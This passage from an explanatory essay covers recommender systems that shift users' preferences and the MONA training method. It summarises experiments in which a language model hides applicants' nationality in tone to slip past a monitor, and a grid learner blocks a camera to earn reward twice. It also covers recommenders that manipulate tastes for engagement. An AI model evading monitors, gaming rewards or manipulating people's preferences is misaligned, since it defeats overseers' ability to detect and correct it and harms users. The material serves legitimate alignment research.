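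3. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the recorded choices.
4. To test a new recommender, the designers let it offer lists to the model, add the model's simulated choices to the history, and repeat.

Designers can't observe preferences directly, so they have to assume the choice model in the second step. Carroll and colleagues assume that people are exponentially more likely to choose items they value more. In their tests, a moderately wrong choice model did little damage, and designers could detect the error because the model predicted choices less accurately.

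They use two baselines for safe preferences: those the user started with, and those the user would develop with a recommender that picks at random. The second is meant to approximate having no recommender, although on the news page random picking would itself create a taste for alarm. If $x_t$ is the chosen item, $u_t$ the user's preferences and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the baseline preferences, their measure of unwanted change is

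$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

This is the extra value that users see in the recommended items because their preferences have changed.

#### The simulated results

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. They made users with certain tastes more predictable, so a recommender could gain by shifting people toward those tastes. The table gives total scores per user for the items each recommender led people to choose. "Long-term" recommenders maximise engagement over the whole run.

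| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Long-term, penalised, trained on the learned user model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

The ordinary long-term recommender changed users' preferences so much that the items they ended up choosing had no value by their original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Some of the improvement follows automatically from the training objective, which included the metrics in the last two columns. The bottom row is better evidence for the method because it shows that a designer with only logs and a learned user model could get nearly the same result as one who trained on the users themselves.

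The user model correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one when both were trained inside the model, but it greatly understated the harm done by the unpenalised one. For the unpenalised recommender, it predicted a total of 7.17 across the three measures, when the true total was 3.36. For the penalised one, it predicted 15.15, and the true total was 15.52.

#### How large a penalty

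The news page shows how much depends on the size of the penalty. With one baseline and a penalty of $\nu D$, the learner's score is

$$\text{actual clicks} - \nu\,(\text{actual clicks} - \text{clicks with the baseline taste}).$$

At $\nu = 1$, the actual clicks cancel, leaving the path-specific score. When $\nu$ is below 1, the learner still gains from changing tastes. Carroll and colleagues gave all three columns equal weight in training, which is equivalent to a penalty of one third for each baseline. On the news page over two weeks, these weights would give alarming stories a score of $0.26 + 0.17 + 0.21 = 0.64$ and calm ones 0.60, so the page would still encourage a taste for alarming stories.

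When $\nu$ is above 1, the extra clicks from a changed taste count against the learner, so the penalty can also prevent accidental changes. In the edition that started at $a = 0.3$, alarming stories average 0.28 actual clicks, and 0.21 with the taste held fixed. A penalty with $\nu$ above about 1.14 would make calm stories the better choice, but it would also discourage changes that readers would welcome. If the owner sets $\nu$ by trying several values and keeping the one that brings the most clicks, this outer loop will select a penalty too weak to prevent the change in taste.

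### Which preferences should count

Both methods leave the choice of baseline to the designer. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine whether a general rule could determine the baseline. They add a variable $\theta$ to the Markov decision process to represent the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. Each value of $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same event can be good under one reward function and bad under another.

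Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently wants the system never to show them to him, even if he comes to believe them. If he did come to believe them, he would want the system always to show them to him, even if he later stopped believing. No policy is best under both reward functions, and Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous.

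One common objective scores each step by the person's preferences at that moment, $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$. Recommenders that maximise long-run clicks do roughly this. The first exposure scores −100 under Bob's original preferences, but every later one scores 100 under his new ones, so the best policy over any run of more than two steps is to change his preferences.

Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences, $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$, protects him if he starts out as a sceptic. If he starts out as a believer, the best policy keeps showing him conspiracy theories and does not help him change his mind. The same objective can favour influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant scored by his initial preferences should push him to become a poet.

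Adding $\theta$ to the state, as a reinforcement learning researcher might suggest, lets the system predict how Bob will change but doesn't settle whether the Bob from before or after the change should judge the result. The mathematics alone may not settle this either, because the same numbers could describe an influence most people would approve of if the story were about education instead of conspiracies.

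Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including one of their own that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. They conclude that each either permits influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that it makes doing nothing the best action in many settings. This is a strong argument against expecting one formula to work everywhere, but a weaker one against choosing a baseline for a single product whose designers know what kind of change they are worried about. Carroll and colleagues also note that people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

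### Approval in place of a baseline

MONA, the myopic method of Farquhar and colleagues, maximizes the immediate reward $r(s,a)$ plus the overseer's approval $r^A(s,a)$. In its diagram, no path leads from later states to the reward for the current action. MONA does not require a measure of taste or a baseline.

In the edition that starts at $a = 0.3$, an alarming story earns 0.21 now and a calm one 0.20. An editor who expects alarm to change readers' taste, and thinks this is bad for them, could mark alarming stories down by 0.05, and the learner would then run calm ones. But an editor who approved whatever would bring more clicks next week would mark alarming stories up. MONA limits the learner to plans whose value the overseer can see, so protecting readers also depends on the overseer's values.

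#### What myopia costs

In theory, looking only one step ahead need not reduce the learner's performance. Suppose $r^A$ is exactly the future reward that would follow if an expert's policy $\pi$ took over after this action. The sum of the immediate reward and $r^A$ is then $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the quantity that a critic estimates. Choosing the action with the highest $Q^\pi(s,a)$ in every state gives a policy at least as good as the expert's, and therefore an optimal one if the expert is optimal.

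Real overseers can't forecast that well. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it, so a learner trained with MONA would have been very unlikely to find it. In Go, where the reward is exact, ruling out such moves only weakens play. When the reward is a poor measure of what people want, a strategy the overseer doesn't understand may be brilliant or a way of cheating, and the overseer can't tell which.

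#### The experiments

In the test-writing task, ordinary training reached a higher reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on good tests that the model hadn't written, which are the better measure of performance.

A second experiment tested for hidden messages. A language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality did so every time. The model given ordinary training learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and the monitor almost never detected this. Changing only the nationality in the applications sharply lowered that model's score. The model trained with MONA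 scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its score.

In the same task, the problem returned when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on an outcome, the loan decision that a frozen model made from the rewritten text. The learner soon used tone to steer the frozen model, and nationality affected the decisions again.

In the third experiment, a learner on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so a learner could score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. With accurate approval, learners that planned one step ahead did the intended task, while those with longer horizons blocked the camera. With noisy approval, a learner needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but some horizons still gave good performance without cheating.

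These experiments support the claim that MONA removes a reward for setting up later gains, but none of them involved a person whose preferences could change. The learner can still gain by misleading the overseer. It can also begin a harmful sequence by accident if the first step is rewarded, as alarming stories are for readers who start at $a = 0.3$.

#### A test of learned approval

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal overseer in the camera task with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated whether an action was intended behaviour or cheating, and the difference between their estimates served as the approval.

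| Training | Cheated | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The top two rows come from data that the original researchers released, so these rows don't independently confirm the result. The bottom row is weak evidence about safety, because a learner that fails at almost everything has few chances to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. With longer training, the learner might have become competent or learned to cheat.

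The learned overseer also needed examples of cheating to train on, but MONA is attractive mainly because it should work when nobody can recognise the cheating. A company that used such an overseer on real people would probably keep retraining it on how approved actions turned out, which would make approval depend on outcomes again.
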